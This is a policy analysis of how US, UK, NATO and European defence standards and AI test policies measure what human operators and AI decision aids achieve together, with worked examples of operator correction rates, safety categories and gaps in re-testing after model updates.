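| Defence Standard 00-251 | Issue 2, 2021 | Human factors requirements in UK contracts | Plan the human factors work and show that the product suits its users |
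| MIL-STD-1472 | H, 2020 | Design of equipment for human use | Meet the design criteria |
| MIL-STD-46855 | A, 2011 | The human engineering process | Analyse tasks and workload, design for operators and test the result |
| MIL-STD-882 | E, 2012, amended 2023 | System safety | Find hazards, reduce the risks and document what remains |
| Instruction 5000.95 | 2022 | How Pentagon programmes manage human systems integration | Only what the contract passes on |

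There is little sign that these standards are being rewritten for AI. In August, Heaphy (2026) set out the US defence standards office's priorities in *Defense Standardization Program Townhall*. They include procedures, formatting rules and digital formats, but not human factors. However, the office's database holds more than 28,000 active standards, so a short overview could easily omit a revision to one of them. The Department of War's *Human Systems Integration* page uses the department's new name but still relies on Instruction 5000.95. Britain's Ministry of Defence aims to review JSP 912 every two years, so the 2024 guidance was due for review in March 2026.

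### What British projects already have to do

The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 1* (2021) applies to every defence purchase, including off-the-shelf products and upgrades. Staff must use Standard 00-251 when they contract for a supplier's human factors work. The accompanying guidance, *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 2* (2024), already describes the operator as Helmer does: "without the user the system is incomplete". It adds that many projects still leave the user out.

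Under JSP 912, a project team describes the product's intended users and analyses the human factors risks early. For each human factors requirement, the team must agree on a threshold, an owner and a way to demonstrate compliance. Representative users should evaluate prototypes. The supplier typically runs the tests, while ministry staff check the test plans, observe the tests and review the reports.

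Under the guidance, teams should also check that added technology does not reduce human capability. This check is very useful for AI. For the drone software, teams could do it by comparing analysts who use the software with analysts who search by eye.

The project still has to supply the numbers, because Standard 00-251 contains generic requirements for teams to adapt. One requirement in the draft that Anthony and Boardman presented was that the system shall "accommodate the cognitive capabilities" of its specified users. According to the 2024 guidance, generic requirements like this are not measurable until someone adapts them to the product.

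Anthony and Boardman recommend a more testable form of requirement, in which the system lets the user complete a task in a given time under given conditions. For example, an analyst might have to report each vehicle within 20 seconds at night. An analyst who accepts every mark the software makes without looking would pass. If the software were 95% accurate, this analyst would still pass with an added accuracy target of 90%. The requirement has to measure what the analyst does when the software is wrong.

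### Dividing the work when the machine's behaviour is learned

Some requirements depend on people and technology together. The JSP 912 guidance advises teams to break these down to find the human part, which works well when the machine has fixed functions. For example, if a gun has to fire one round every ten seconds and its mechanism needs four seconds for each round, the loader has the other six.

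When an AI adviser changes, the operator's task changes too. Suppose the operator and machine together must be right 96% of the time, and the operator wrongly changes 1% of the machine's correct outputs. If the machine is 90% accurate, the operator has to correct 69% of its errors. If it is 95% accurate, the operator has to correct only 39%, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot. If the operator corrects only 30% of them, the combined accuracy is 95.6%, which misses the requirement even though the machine has improved. A correction target that the team sets at the start could therefore be wrong after the first update.

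The American process standard has a similar weakness. It requires contractors to estimate each operator's accuracy, speed and workload, and to make comparable estimates for the equipment. Contractors use these estimates to divide the work between operators and equipment, and refine the estimates later. But separate estimates do not predict how well operators and equipment perform together. In the earlier example, analysts and software did worse together than either did alone.

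Even so, much of this process would help an AI project. *MIL-STD-46855A* lists the probability and severity of human error, and the potential for recovering from it, among the items for task analysis. For the drone software, the team would have to consider how often an analyst might accept a wrong mark, how much harm that could do and whether anyone could still correct it. The standard also requires designs to provide decision support that reduces the need for people to decide under uncertainty or stress.

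An AI adviser supports decisions but can also add uncertainty, because the operator has to decide whether to believe it. The chance that the operator accepts a wrong mark depends on what the wrong marks look like. Engineers can work out many of a conventional machine's failures from its design, but they discover a learned model's failures mostly by running it, and each retraining can change those failures. A task analysis is still worth doing, but the team has to update its error estimates with test results from the current version of the model.

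Evaluation is even harder if the operators and the AI both change. JSP 936 suggests considering training in which humans and AI learn from each other's behaviour. Where projects do this, the Ministry of Defence requires assurance of each team's overall behaviour, case by case. Results from one crew would be weak evidence about another crew whose AI had learned to behave differently.

### A readable display can still mislead

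MIL-STD-1472 also has an aim close to Helmer's. The Department of Defense (2019) said the standard was meant to help "integrate the human as part of the system". *MIL-STD-1472 › Historical Revision Information*, a page from the standards seller Document Center, lists the reliability of "personnel-equipment combinations" among the aims of human engineering.

The standard pursues these aims through criteria for the design of equipment. Intertek Inform's *Human Engineering* (2020) lists Edition H, which has 456 pages of these criteria, as current. The contents list of an older edition, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1472F Human Engineering*, has only one general clause on automation, alongside clauses on matters such as the use of colour. Edition H may cover automation more fully, but its scope is still design criteria.

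Such criteria can establish that an operator can read a display, but not that the operator should believe it. Suppose the drone software shows its confidence in each mark in large, clear figures. If only 70% of the marks shown with 90% confidence are right, an analyst who trusts the figure will accept three wrong marks in every ten. Making the figure easier to read could even lead analysts to accept more wrong marks. A more legible display would also not have saved the Tornado that the Patriot system misidentified.

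Good displays are still necessary. An analyst with 20 seconds per vehicle cannot use a confidence figure that is hard to find. The design criteria also let engineers reject a poor screen before operators spend time on it in a trial. But the buyer must also check whether the confidence figures match the software's real accuracy, and whether analysts correct more errors when they can see those figures.

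### Safety credit for human control

MIL-STD-882E defines a system to include its personnel. It requires a programme to identify hazards, assess the severity and probability of the accidents they could cause, and reduce the risk. Engineers can rarely estimate the probability of software failure from past data, so the standard bases the amount of software safety work on the severity of the possible accident and on how much control the software has.

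For software whose failure could kill someone, the required work is:

| What the software does | Analyse requirements and architecture | Analyse design | Analyse code | In-depth safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no chance for anyone to intervene | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acts, but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issues a command that a person or another control has to complete, with independent safeguards | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
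| Informs an operator's decision, but the operator does not have to act to prevent an accident | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Giving the final decision to a person can therefore reduce the software analysis that the standard requires. Engineers have to analyse the code of a gun that fires by itself, but they don't have to if an operator must complete the firing command and the design includes independent safeguards.

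The category depends on the system's design, not on how well operators perform. Suppose the gun's software wrongly selects a friendly aircraft in one of every 1,000 encounters. If operators reject 99% of these selections, the gun fires on a friendly aircraft once in 100,000 encounters. If they reject only half, it does so once in 2,000. The risk is 50 times as high, but the software stays in the same category.

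The standard's preferred remedy is to remove the hazard through design, and it ranks procedures and training last, so it does not rely on people alone to prevent accidents. The programme must also assess the risk of the whole accident, whichever category the software is in, and confirm through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that its safety measures are effective.

That choice of methods can allow a weak operator check to pass. A thorough team could plant false targets and count how many the operators reject, while a less thorough one could inspect the stop button, read the training plan and declare the measure effective. A supplement could close this gap by requiring programmes to measure the rate of correct intervention wherever they rely on an operator to prevent a serious accident. Programmes could then use this rate in their existing risk assessments.

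The most demanding category also provides less protection when the software is learned. Engineers can find faults in conventional software by analysing its code, but a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from data, and they cannot read those numbers to find out which aircraft it will misidentify. Testing therefore has to provide more of the evidence, and if operators are one of the safeguards, the tests have to include them.

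### One acceptance, many updates

The JSP 912 guidance calls for the design to be progressively "frozen" during testing and acceptance, with formal control of any changes. This suits a ship's bridge, where the tested version may stay in use for years. If an AI product is updated monthly, however, the test evidence could be out of date within weeks.

JSP 912 also covers the period after acceptance. The Ministry of Defence expects service use to test a system much more than the earlier trials did, and wants feedback from operators, maintainers and trainers. Staff should assess how design changes affect people. For a significant modification, the project repeats the earlier steps on a suitable scale, which can mean a full cycle from new requirements to acceptance.

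It is hard to decide which changes count as significant. A retrained model can have the same screen, controls and task as the old one, so an engineer may see no change that affects the operator, even if the model now makes new kinds of error. The guidance acknowledges that the team managing a product in service may have no human factors specialist, and that the person responsible for human factors will probably have other duties. An automatic trigger, such as a compatibility score between model versions falling below a set minimum, would depend less on someone noticing the change.

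The Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems Part 3* (2016), from the first issue of Standard 00-251, explicitly covers upgraded and updated products, so suppliers cannot easily argue that updates are outside the standard.

JSP 912 sets a lighter process for off-the-shelf products, with much less testing and acceptance work, because their developers have already completed the design. The guidance notes that these products have often had extensive user testing. But office workers' approval of a commercial AI product is little evidence of how well it will work for tired analysts in a command post. The guidance partly addresses this by advising extra attention to training and personnel. It also warns that a system built from many off-the-shelf parts may need nearly as much work as a new design. That warning applies to the chain of AI tools that the US Air Force connected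 in May 2026.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) also calls for "frequent and iterative end user validation" under defined operational conditions. This is a good basis for testing updates, but it concerns features and usability, so it could miss cases where analysts find a new version easier to use but correct fewer of its errors.

### A goal without a number

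Human systems integration in the Pentagon aims to increase "total system performance". Slides from 2024 on the website of the US National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) define this as what the human, hardware and software achieve together in the system's intended conditions. This is almost exactly Helmer's human-inclusive system.

Setting total system performance as the goal leaves open how to measure it. One programme could report the share of correct decisions, another the time per decision and another the reduction in operators. All three could claim an improvement, even if the operators made more mistakes. The definition also covers affordability, so lower cost could offset lower accuracy unless the buyer sets a separate limit on errors.

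Instruction 5000.95 also directs the department's own staff, so it affects a supplier only through the contract. An industry standard, SAE International's *SAE6906 Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2019), partly fills this gap by covering the work of contractors and subcontractors from design to disposal. It excludes the government's own activities, so a contract that cites it would still need separate terms for a trial the military runs.

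Many contracts leave out human factors work. Ratanaphruks (2026), in *User-in-the-Loop or User-Out-of-the-Loop*, explains that when a tender does not ask for this work, companies competing on price have a reason to drop it. Human performance is also often missing from a programme's key performance parameters, the measures that matter most when the Pentagon develops a capability. Where human factors reviews happen only at major milestones, feedback arrives too slowly for software that changes continually.

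Ratanaphruks scored ten US military software programmes on how they were bought and developed, and on how well they turned out for users. Programmes with conditions that favoured work with users tended to have better outcomes. The evidence is limited because the scores came from public sources and faults in newer programmes had had less time to emerge. In one programme, the Army intelligence system DCGS-A, poor usability led users to prefer commercial tools. Another, AFATDS, which coordinates artillery fire, scored well on outcomes even with traditional contractors. It had human factors specialists and regular sessions with soldiers, which suggests that existing methods can work when programmes use them.

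A new process for setting military requirements replaced the old one in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The Pentagon could use the new process to make these standards more binding by treating the combined performance of operator and machine as a key parameter for AI products.

### New standards or supplements

Most of what AI needs could go into supplements to the existing standards. Engineers and contract officers already know these standards, which treat the operator as part of the system and require task analysis and work with users. A separate AI standard could lead a project to test the model and the interface separately, with nobody responsible for the combined result.

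Britain has had trouble with too many human factors documents. Anthony and Boardman describe guidance that was inconsistent and sometimes contradictory, including a defence standard of more than 1,000 pages. The Ministry of Defence replaced that standard with a shorter one, and the current issue, *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021), has 90 pages. A second large standard for AI could bring the confusion back.

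A ministry could start by adding requirements for AI advisers to its next contract, because the 2016 text of Standard 00-251 lets projects tailor, supplement or replace its generic requirements. Anthony and Boardman's template needs only two additions for an AI adviser: a minimum share of the machine's errors that users must correct, which an analyst who accepted every output would fail to meet, and a maximum share of its correct outputs that users may wrongly override.

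Supplements work less well for the measurement method. If each standard defined the correction rate differently, a British buyer could not compare its results with those of an American trial of the same product. The rules for choosing operators and calculating the margin of error also need to be the same everywhere. The definition and these rules belong in one short document that the other standards can cite. US officials have recognised a need to modernise, and NDIA slides from 2023 list updates to the older military standards among their aims.

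Better standards will not help if projects ignore them. In 2016, Anthony and Boardman complained that projects often treated human factors as a secondary duty and involved users too late. A supplement should therefore make an operator trial a condition of acceptance, so that projects cannot drop it when schedules slip.

In the table, "partly" means that the standard addresses the need but leaves the project team to choose the measure, the number of people or the threshold.

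| Standard | Operator inside the boundary | Combined-performance metric | Trust calibration | Adequate operator sample | Re-test trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 912 | Yes | Partly: the project sets its own measures | No set measure | Partly: representative users, but no minimum number | Partly: after significant changes |
| Defence Standard 00-251 | Yes | Partly: generic requirements to adapt | No set measure | No set number | Partly: covers upgrades and updates |
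| MIL-STD-1472 | Yes, in its stated purpose | No: criteria for equipment design | No set measure | No set number | No set trigger |
| MIL-STD-46855 | Yes | Partly: separate estimates for operator and equipment | No set measure | Partly: representative users, but no minimum number | No set trigger for model updates |
| MIL-STD-882 | Yes | Partly: accident risk, without a required intervention rate | No set measure | No set number | Partly: changes prompt a new look at hazards, but not necessarily an operator test |
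| Instruction 5000.95 | Yes | Partly: total system performance, without a formula | No set measure | No set number | No set trigger for model updates |

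## How current AI test policies treat the operator

The US and British defence ministries have also written policies for AI, which come closer to Helmer's proposal than the older standards do. The most detailed one on testing, the American Manual 5000.101, counts the human as part of the system. It requires operational testers to evaluate how well people can predict an AI system's behaviour and react when it goes wrong. But it sets no thresholds, gives much fuller instructions about datasets than about operators, and does not apply to generative AI.

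Two of the four main documents are binding, and the other two are advice.

| Document | Force | Software that advises an analyst | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual 5000.101, December 2024 | Binds Pentagon staff | Covered | Excluded |
| US guidebook on AI-enabled systems, February 2025 | Advice | Covered | Fuller treatment left to later releases |
| US guidebook on autonomous systems, September 2025 | Advice | Left out, unless it is part of a system that acts physically | Not excluded by name |
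| JSP 936 Part 1, November 2024 | "Must" clauses bind British ministry staff, who can tailor them | Covered | Covered |

### What the American manual asks testers to do

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 tells testers to work out what "the DoD system (including the human)" is meant to do, how it will do it and what might prevent it. Each programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must also evaluate how the AI model interacts with the human-machine team, so scores for the model alone are not enough. The manual also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, which could include the eye tracking that Conroy mentioned in Seoul. It presents these assessments as a way to inform the design, not as grounds for rejecting a product.

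The manual lists eight aspects of human-machine integration for testers to evaluate but gives no passing standard for any of them. The right-hand column below shows how a team could complete six of them for the drone software, with illustrative figures.

| What testers must evaluate | A result that could decide whether the product passes |
|---|---|
| How often the system does its tasks correctly, and how fast it responds | Analysts report 90% of military vehicles, each within 20 seconds |
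| How well the user can predict and interpret the system, including outside its expected limits | Analysts predict 70% of the software's failures on new clips, with at most 20% false alarms |
| Whether confidence exists between the user and the system | Analysts use the software less in conditions where it is less accurate |
| Whether the user can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | Analysts correct 60% of planted errors |
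| Whether the instructions and resources are adequate | Analysts reach these figures after the standard two-day course |
| Whether the human-machine team is effective | Analysts with the software do better than analysts or software alone |

The lack of thresholds is defensible because the manual applies to everything from missile defence to logistics software, and no single correction rate would suit them all. The lack of a common method is harder to defend, since one programme could comply by planting errors to see whether users react to unexpected behaviour, while another could comply by asking users whether they think they would. The manual makes the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, responsible for guidance on test methods and on how to define requirements for AI, so CDAO already has the authority to supply the missing definitions.

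A crew can have complete confidence in a system that doesn't deserve it, as the Patriot crews did. Testers who apply the item on confidence by looking only for the "existence of confidence" would pass that crew.

### Where the wording returns to the software

The manual uses "accuracy" in two ways. In its instructions for operational tests, accuracy is how often the whole system performs its tasks correctly. In its glossary, the accuracy of an AI-enabled system is the percentage of correct predictions or classifications the model makes on a dataset. For the earlier example of a 95% accurate machine whose operator spoils more outputs than they fix, accuracy is 91.25% under the first definition and 95% under the second, and a report could cite the manual for either figure.

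The model's figure is more likely to appear, because every test strategy must include model metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. For the drone software, precision is the share of vehicles marked as military that really are military, and recall is the share of military vehicles that the software marks. Testers could easily recalculate both from the analysts' finished reports, but the manual does not tell them to.

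"Workload" has a similar problem. In human factors, it means how hard the operator has to work, but the manual defines it as how much work the system can handle. That might be 40 vehicles an hour if the tester counts the analyst as part of the system, or 4,000 if the tester considers only the software. Neither figure shows whether the analyst is close to exhaustion. The cognitive and physiological assessments could, if the test team chooses to use them that way.

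Test teams also have to define what makes a test adequate. The manual gives two examples, both about data: how much the test dataset differs from the training data, and how closely it matches the real operating environment. A trial with a million varied, realistic images and three analysts would do well on both measures. But if each analyst's results are as correlated as in the earlier example (*ρ* = 0.2), the three analysts would provide no more information than 15 independent results, however many images they reviewed. An observed correction rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 23 percentage points.

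The department's manual requires testers to keep an independent dataset that developers never see and that includes cases unlike the training data. It has no matching rule for people, such as one barring operators who helped develop the product from the final trial. It requires test teams to include experts in AI, learning models and data, but does not mention human factors specialists. The department's general Instruction 5000.98 fills part of the gap by requiring trained operators and realistic conditions.

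The manual goes further than the older standards on re-testing. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new operational tests after the system enters service. The test strategy must also include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing. A shorter training course or the loss of experienced analysts is not clearly a change in either, so a programme would have to add these triggers itself.

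### What the exclusion of generative AI means

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or other advanced types, and the department promised to update it when test procedures for them mature.

That update had not appeared by the summer of 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries as recent as 10 July 2026, shows the manual with its original date and no change number. The four other manuals from the same test office are also unchanged since December 2024. The department has not stopped writing test rules, since another office published a new manual on cyber testing in February 2026.

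The AI test manual excludes language models and systems that learn by reinforcement, but militaries can still field them. If the agents in Agent Network, the project to give AI agents to commanders, run on language models, the manual's list of human-machine questions does not apply to them. The Department of Defense describes reinforcement learning as suited to making a sequence of choices in a changing and perhaps hostile environment, which is much of what militaries want from autonomous machines. Instruction 5000.98 still provides general rules for operational tests, but the AI manual added the questions about prediction, confidence and unexpected behaviour.

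Immature test procedures are a fair reason to leave out detailed tests of the models, but a weaker reason to leave out the operator. Testers can plant a wrong answer and see whether the operator catches it, regardless of how the model was trained. This method does not work for tasks without an agreed right answer, such as planning an attack.

### What the two guidebooks add

The guidebooks deal mainly with developmental testing, and test teams can ignore them without breaking a rule.

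The February 2025 guidebook handles trust better than the manual does, because it calls for calibrated trust instead of just confidence. It also summarises recommended actions for testing a range of human systems concepts, and it advises testers to challenge requirements early by asking whether a practical test programme could check them. For example, the requirement that operators stop the gun in 99% of trials is testable in principle, but demonstrating it takes at least 299 trials. A project with 30 operators who can each do one trial should therefore change the test or the requirement before signing a contract.

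The guidebook doesn't focus on systems whose only AI is a set of human-written rules, because testing them is ordinary software testing. That makes sense for the software, but operators have to decide whether to believe a classification however it was produced, as the Patriot crews did. Buyers of rule-based decision software would therefore also benefit from the guidebook's advice on operators.

The September 2025 guidebook, which the Department of Defense states "is not a directive", covers autonomous systems that act physically in the world, including those that team up with people. It excludes human decision aids that do not physically act and automated tasks in human-operated systems. It therefore covers an autonomous drone but not the software that marks vehicles for an analyst, even though a wrong mark could also get someone killed. That software falls under the February guidebook,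 so a project that combines both kinds of system has to use both guidebooks.

The later guidebook states that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Many military systems fall in between, with an operator who supervises and can step in. Testers then have to show that the operator can actually do so. If the operator can't, the designer has given up responsibility to someone who can't exercise it. The department acknowledges that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often subjective, untestable or poorly defined.

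### How firm JSP 936 is

The UK Ministry of Defence policy covers more technology than the American manual. It applies, for example, to reinforcement learning in command systems and large language models in personnel work. It excludes common office tools if the risk from their output is low.

The policy's compulsory clauses allow some flexibility. The cover note calls the policy an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance. If an AI application makes compliance impossible, a team can tailor the requirements, but must assess and manage the extra risk.

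Some of the most important steps concerning operators are only recommendations. Projects must involve users in testing, but the ministry only recommends that they find out how strongly the AI influences those users' decisions and identify other sources of information that an operator could check. It also recommends, but does not require, that an expert check the AI's output when it supports important or risky decisions. An operator with no other source cannot detect an outdated target record, so a second source should be compulsory, at least for targeting.

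The approval process has a weakness like the one in the American safety standard. Projects are supposed to rate the ethical risk that would remain in each use of AI if their safeguards worked as intended, and this rating determines who approves the use. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's second most senior official or, exceptionally, to ministers. Major risks go to defence-level bodies, and moderate and minor ones stay with the organisation running the project.

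Suppose the drone software poses a severe risk because it could cause a strike on civilians. The project lists the analyst's check as a safeguard, assumes it works and rates the remaining risk as moderate. At that rating, the organisation can approve its own project. Unless someone measures how many errors the analyst corrects, the risk rating falls by the same amount whether the figure is 20% or 70%. Senior leaders must keep evidence for their risk decisions, so a careful leader could insist on an operator trial, but the policy does not explicitly require one.

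### What has followed JSP 936

The ministry left several matters to Part 2 of the policy, including a framework for assessing ethical risk, guidance on AI life cycles and more detail on the duties of senior officials. It did not specifically promise a method for measuring how well people and AI perform together.

Part 2 exists but is not public. *Supporting Resources*, a page from a training tool that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to create, gives Part 2's title as an ethical risk assessment toolkit and directs readers to their ministry contacts. Part 2 may cover operators more fully than its title suggests, but a start-up without such contacts can't design a product to meet guidance it can't see. The Defence AI Centre has at least published a practitioner's handbook to support the policy. According to Whittaker in *AI and Defence*, the handbook follows the life cycle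 of an AI system.

The published version of Part 1 is still the one from November 2024. The ministry reviews it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is the best public account of how the policy works in practice. By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The ministry described its progress as "formative". A shortage of qualified people was the main difficulty in all of the officers' statements. The organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and turning the policy into practical guidance for particular uses remained an "ongoing task".

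The ministry states in the same document that success depends on human-machine teaming as well as technical performance. It reports on governance, training and risk management, but gives no results from tests with operators. An organisation could submit a good annual statement without knowing how many errors its analysts catch.

Outside reviewers found similar problems. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a June 2026 analysis in which Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty, including human-AI interaction and managing evidence. They concluded that JSP 936 is a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills to work well.

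### Fewer people to question a weak test

The American manual lets test teams choose their own measures, so it is important that someone independent checks their choices. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office issued the manual, is responsible for doing this for programmes on the Pentagon's oversight list.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. DefenseScoop reports that the office previously had 94 people, 82 of them civilians, so the order cut about half the staff and nearly two-thirds of the civilians. Hegseth justified the order in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) by citing an internal review, which had found redundant and non-essential work, not required by law, that hampered the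 fast delivery of good systems to troops. The order would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

Critics feared the loss of an independent judge. Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove critical oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*). Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, urged Hegseth to reverse the decision, arguing that it would lead to service members' deaths and waste money (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025).

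A year later, Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gave the critics some support when it found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. Even if all 45 people in the office did oversight work, each would have almost four systems to oversee. The cuts fell heavily on the officers who assess individual programmes, although the office also gained a technical director.

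The armed services' own test agencies run the trials, so testing with operators continues despite the cuts. But the cuts leave a small office with less time to read test plans and ask why a plan has only three analysts, or why "accuracy" means the model's accuracy. That office also has to write the promised update on generative AI. There is no public evidence yet that the cuts have caused a bad AI product to pass testing.

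### Speed and the limits of a waiver

The Department of War's "AI-first" memorandum of January 2026 also affects operator tests, through its 30-day target for new models and its board that can waive requirements not set by law. Sealevel's *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI Toward Speed*, a guide for defence contractors, describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from developing policy to rapid use in operations.

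Speed and operator testing are compatible under the manual, which already requires testing to keep pace with the development of the AI model. A short operator test focused on what has changed could fit into 30 days. But the operator test is easy to drop because it requires scheduling people, while a team can run a software benchmark overnight.

The waiver power makes each rule's legal status important. The director's role is based on federal law, including a section of the defence authorisation act for 2022. The human-machine questions are listed in a departmental manual, so if the department wants a model quickly, the board could presumably waive any question that is not also required by law.

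The Senate requested the GAO review in its report on the 2026 defence authorisation act. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress needs to set explicit requirements for oversight of programmes outside the major category, including classified programmes and those on the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and fielding. Many AI products are probably too small or too quick to count as major programmes, so they could escape independent review even when a mistake by the operator and machine could kill someone. If Congress extended oversight to such products and required a measured result from typical operators, the board could not waive either.

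## Standards and measurement methods now being developed

Several organisations are working on parts of what Helmer asked for, but none of the main public projects has an agreed way to measure what operators and an AI system achieve together. A NATO research group has come closest, drafting requirements for human control but leaving the thresholds blank. European and British defence bodies have produced guidance, templates and a platform for comparing models. Most of the finished standards that a contract could cite come from civilian bodies.

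### NATO's draft requirements

The NATO research group HFM-330 spent four years studying how people can keep control of AI-based systems. Its members came from seven countries and included Boardman and van Diggelen. Boardman and McNeish describe the results in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, published in the proceedings of the NATO meeting HFM-377. Under the group's working description, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't.

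An earlier NATO team split control into six dimensions, and HFM-330 wrote example requirements for each. The requirements contain bracketed placeholders, such as "[sufficient time]", which every project has to replace with its own measurable criteria. The right-hand column shows tests that could supply these criteria.

| Dimension of control | What the project has to fill in | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
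| Freedom of choice | How much freedom is sufficient | Count the options operators can actually carry out, such as stopping, delaying or changing target |
| Ability to change the system's behaviour | Which functions are sufficient | Tell operators to stop or restrict the system, and record how often they succeed |
| Time to act | How many seconds are sufficient | Time operators from the first alert to the finished action |
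| Understanding of the situation | How accurate it must be | Freeze a simulation and ask questions |
| Understanding of the system | How accurate it must be | Ask which mode the system is in and how old its data are |
| Ability to predict the system | How accurate the predictions must be | Have operators predict its output on new clips |

Filling in the brackets requires care, because a time limit longer than the operators' average response can still be too short. Suppose the anti-drone gun fires 12 seconds after it displays a target unless the operator stops it, and operators need nine seconds on average to recognise a friendly aircraft and press stop. If their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two seconds, about 7% of attempts will take too long. For 99% of attempts to succeed, the gun would have to wait almost 14 seconds.

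Most of the example requirements describe what the system must provide, such as the information a trained person needs to understand the situation. A supplier could claim to meet that requirement by putting the information anywhere on the screen. Boardman and McNeish expect many acceptance tests to involve users, so the buyer should base each requirement on what users achieve. The buyer also needs to measure how well the analyst and system perform together, because an analyst with enough time, information and authority can still reject correct marks.

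The group's final report was still a draft in 2024, and the paper is neither a NATO standard nor British policy. A contract could include the example requirements once the project has added its own criteria, but citing the paper alone would give testers nothing to measure. Boardman and McNeish also want more work on how to reassess control quickly during an operation and on combinations of systems. For example, officers using the chain of AI tools that the US Air Force connected might be able to correct each tool without seeing how an error in the first had affected the third.

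NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board also began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023, aiming to finish it by the end of that year. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions check that their AI projects follow international law and NATO's principles. Certification could reassure a buyer about the supplier's process, but it would not show how many errors a crew catches. Before citing the standard, a buyer would need to check that NATO has issued a final version that suppliers can obtain.

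### Europe's list of human factors requirements

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a white paper by experts from industry, universities and defence ministries. The agency, which supports defence cooperation in the European Union, presents it as "food for thought".

The white paper contains 18 human factors requirements. One requires designers to model situations in which a person is the system's main backup, including when that person is tired or bored or the communications link fails. Another is to develop new objective measures of how crews work together. The experts agreed on the list through months of discussion, without a formal process for defining requirements, and set no thresholds.

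They also suggest three criteria for judging human-machine teams: how well people and AI understand, predict and direct each other. They consider it particularly important to define the right criteria and work out how to measure them, but leave that work to others. Their separate list of trustworthiness properties defines accuracy in terms of models and data, so a contract that copied this definition would not cover errors the operator introduces.

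The experts expect some updates to happen much faster than most test plans allow, such as overnight changes to a model for the next day's mission. They argue that militaries need computer models to predict how teams will perform, because testing and certifying teams in every context would take too long. But Helmer's warning and the later studies of simulated users give little reason to trust such predictions yet.

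The European Defence Agency's *Human Factors Case Study Annex* (2025) comes close to Helmer's proposal, stating that verification "can and should include the human operator". It describes a drone operator who attacks armoured vehicles while the enemy may be jamming her signal. She can steer the drone by hand and risk losing the link, or switch on an autonomous mode that cannot distinguish friendly vehicles from enemy ones and may work poorly in dust. She switches it on, and the video cuts out several hundred metres from the target. Her teammate, watching through another drone, tells her that hers hit the target.

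Once the drone loses its link, the operator cannot correct the AI, so testers would have to measure her decision about whether to use the autonomous mode. Suppose they simulate 100 approaches, and the AI would hit the right vehicle in 80 of them and fail in the other 20. If operators switch it on in 72 of the 80 and 6 of the 20, they prevent 70% of the failures and give up 10% of the successes. These two percentages are like the correction rate and the wrongful override rate, except that the operator has to act before the error happens.

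The European Defence Agency recommends that an expert group select standards suitable for defence and identify what is missing. The agency also has a network of more than 300 military test centres, which could run the same operator trial in several countries. Ministries could copy some of the 18 requirements into contracts now, but would have to add the numbers and tests themselves.

### British and American tools

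Britain's Defence AI Centre developed the AI Model Arena with the company Advai and a government investment fund. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes it as a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once and give suppliers feedback. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality*.

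In September 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence opened an Arena competition for vision software to guide autonomous drones in a swarm. Its notice to suppliers, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, sets out three stages. Models first compete on a dataset. Successful suppliers then work closely with military users for about two weeks, and those selected for the third stage develop their models further from early 2027. The ministry promises to judge how the models "actually perform", but the notice does not mention measuring how people perform with them.

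This order of stages could lead a buyer to eliminate the better product. If the first stage ranked products only by accuracy, the buyer would reject the 90% accurate machine in the earlier example, which did better than its 95% accurate rival once operators used it. This problem matters more for software that advises an analyst than for a drone that acts alone. For advisory software, the ministry could advance several models with similar scores to the second stage and count how many of each model's errors users catch.

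Suppliers had to register on the Arena to enter the competition, so the ministry can already make registration a condition of bidding. But CSIS describes the Arena as a pilot that has not been made permanent, and found no defined process for using its results to monitor a system after it enters service.

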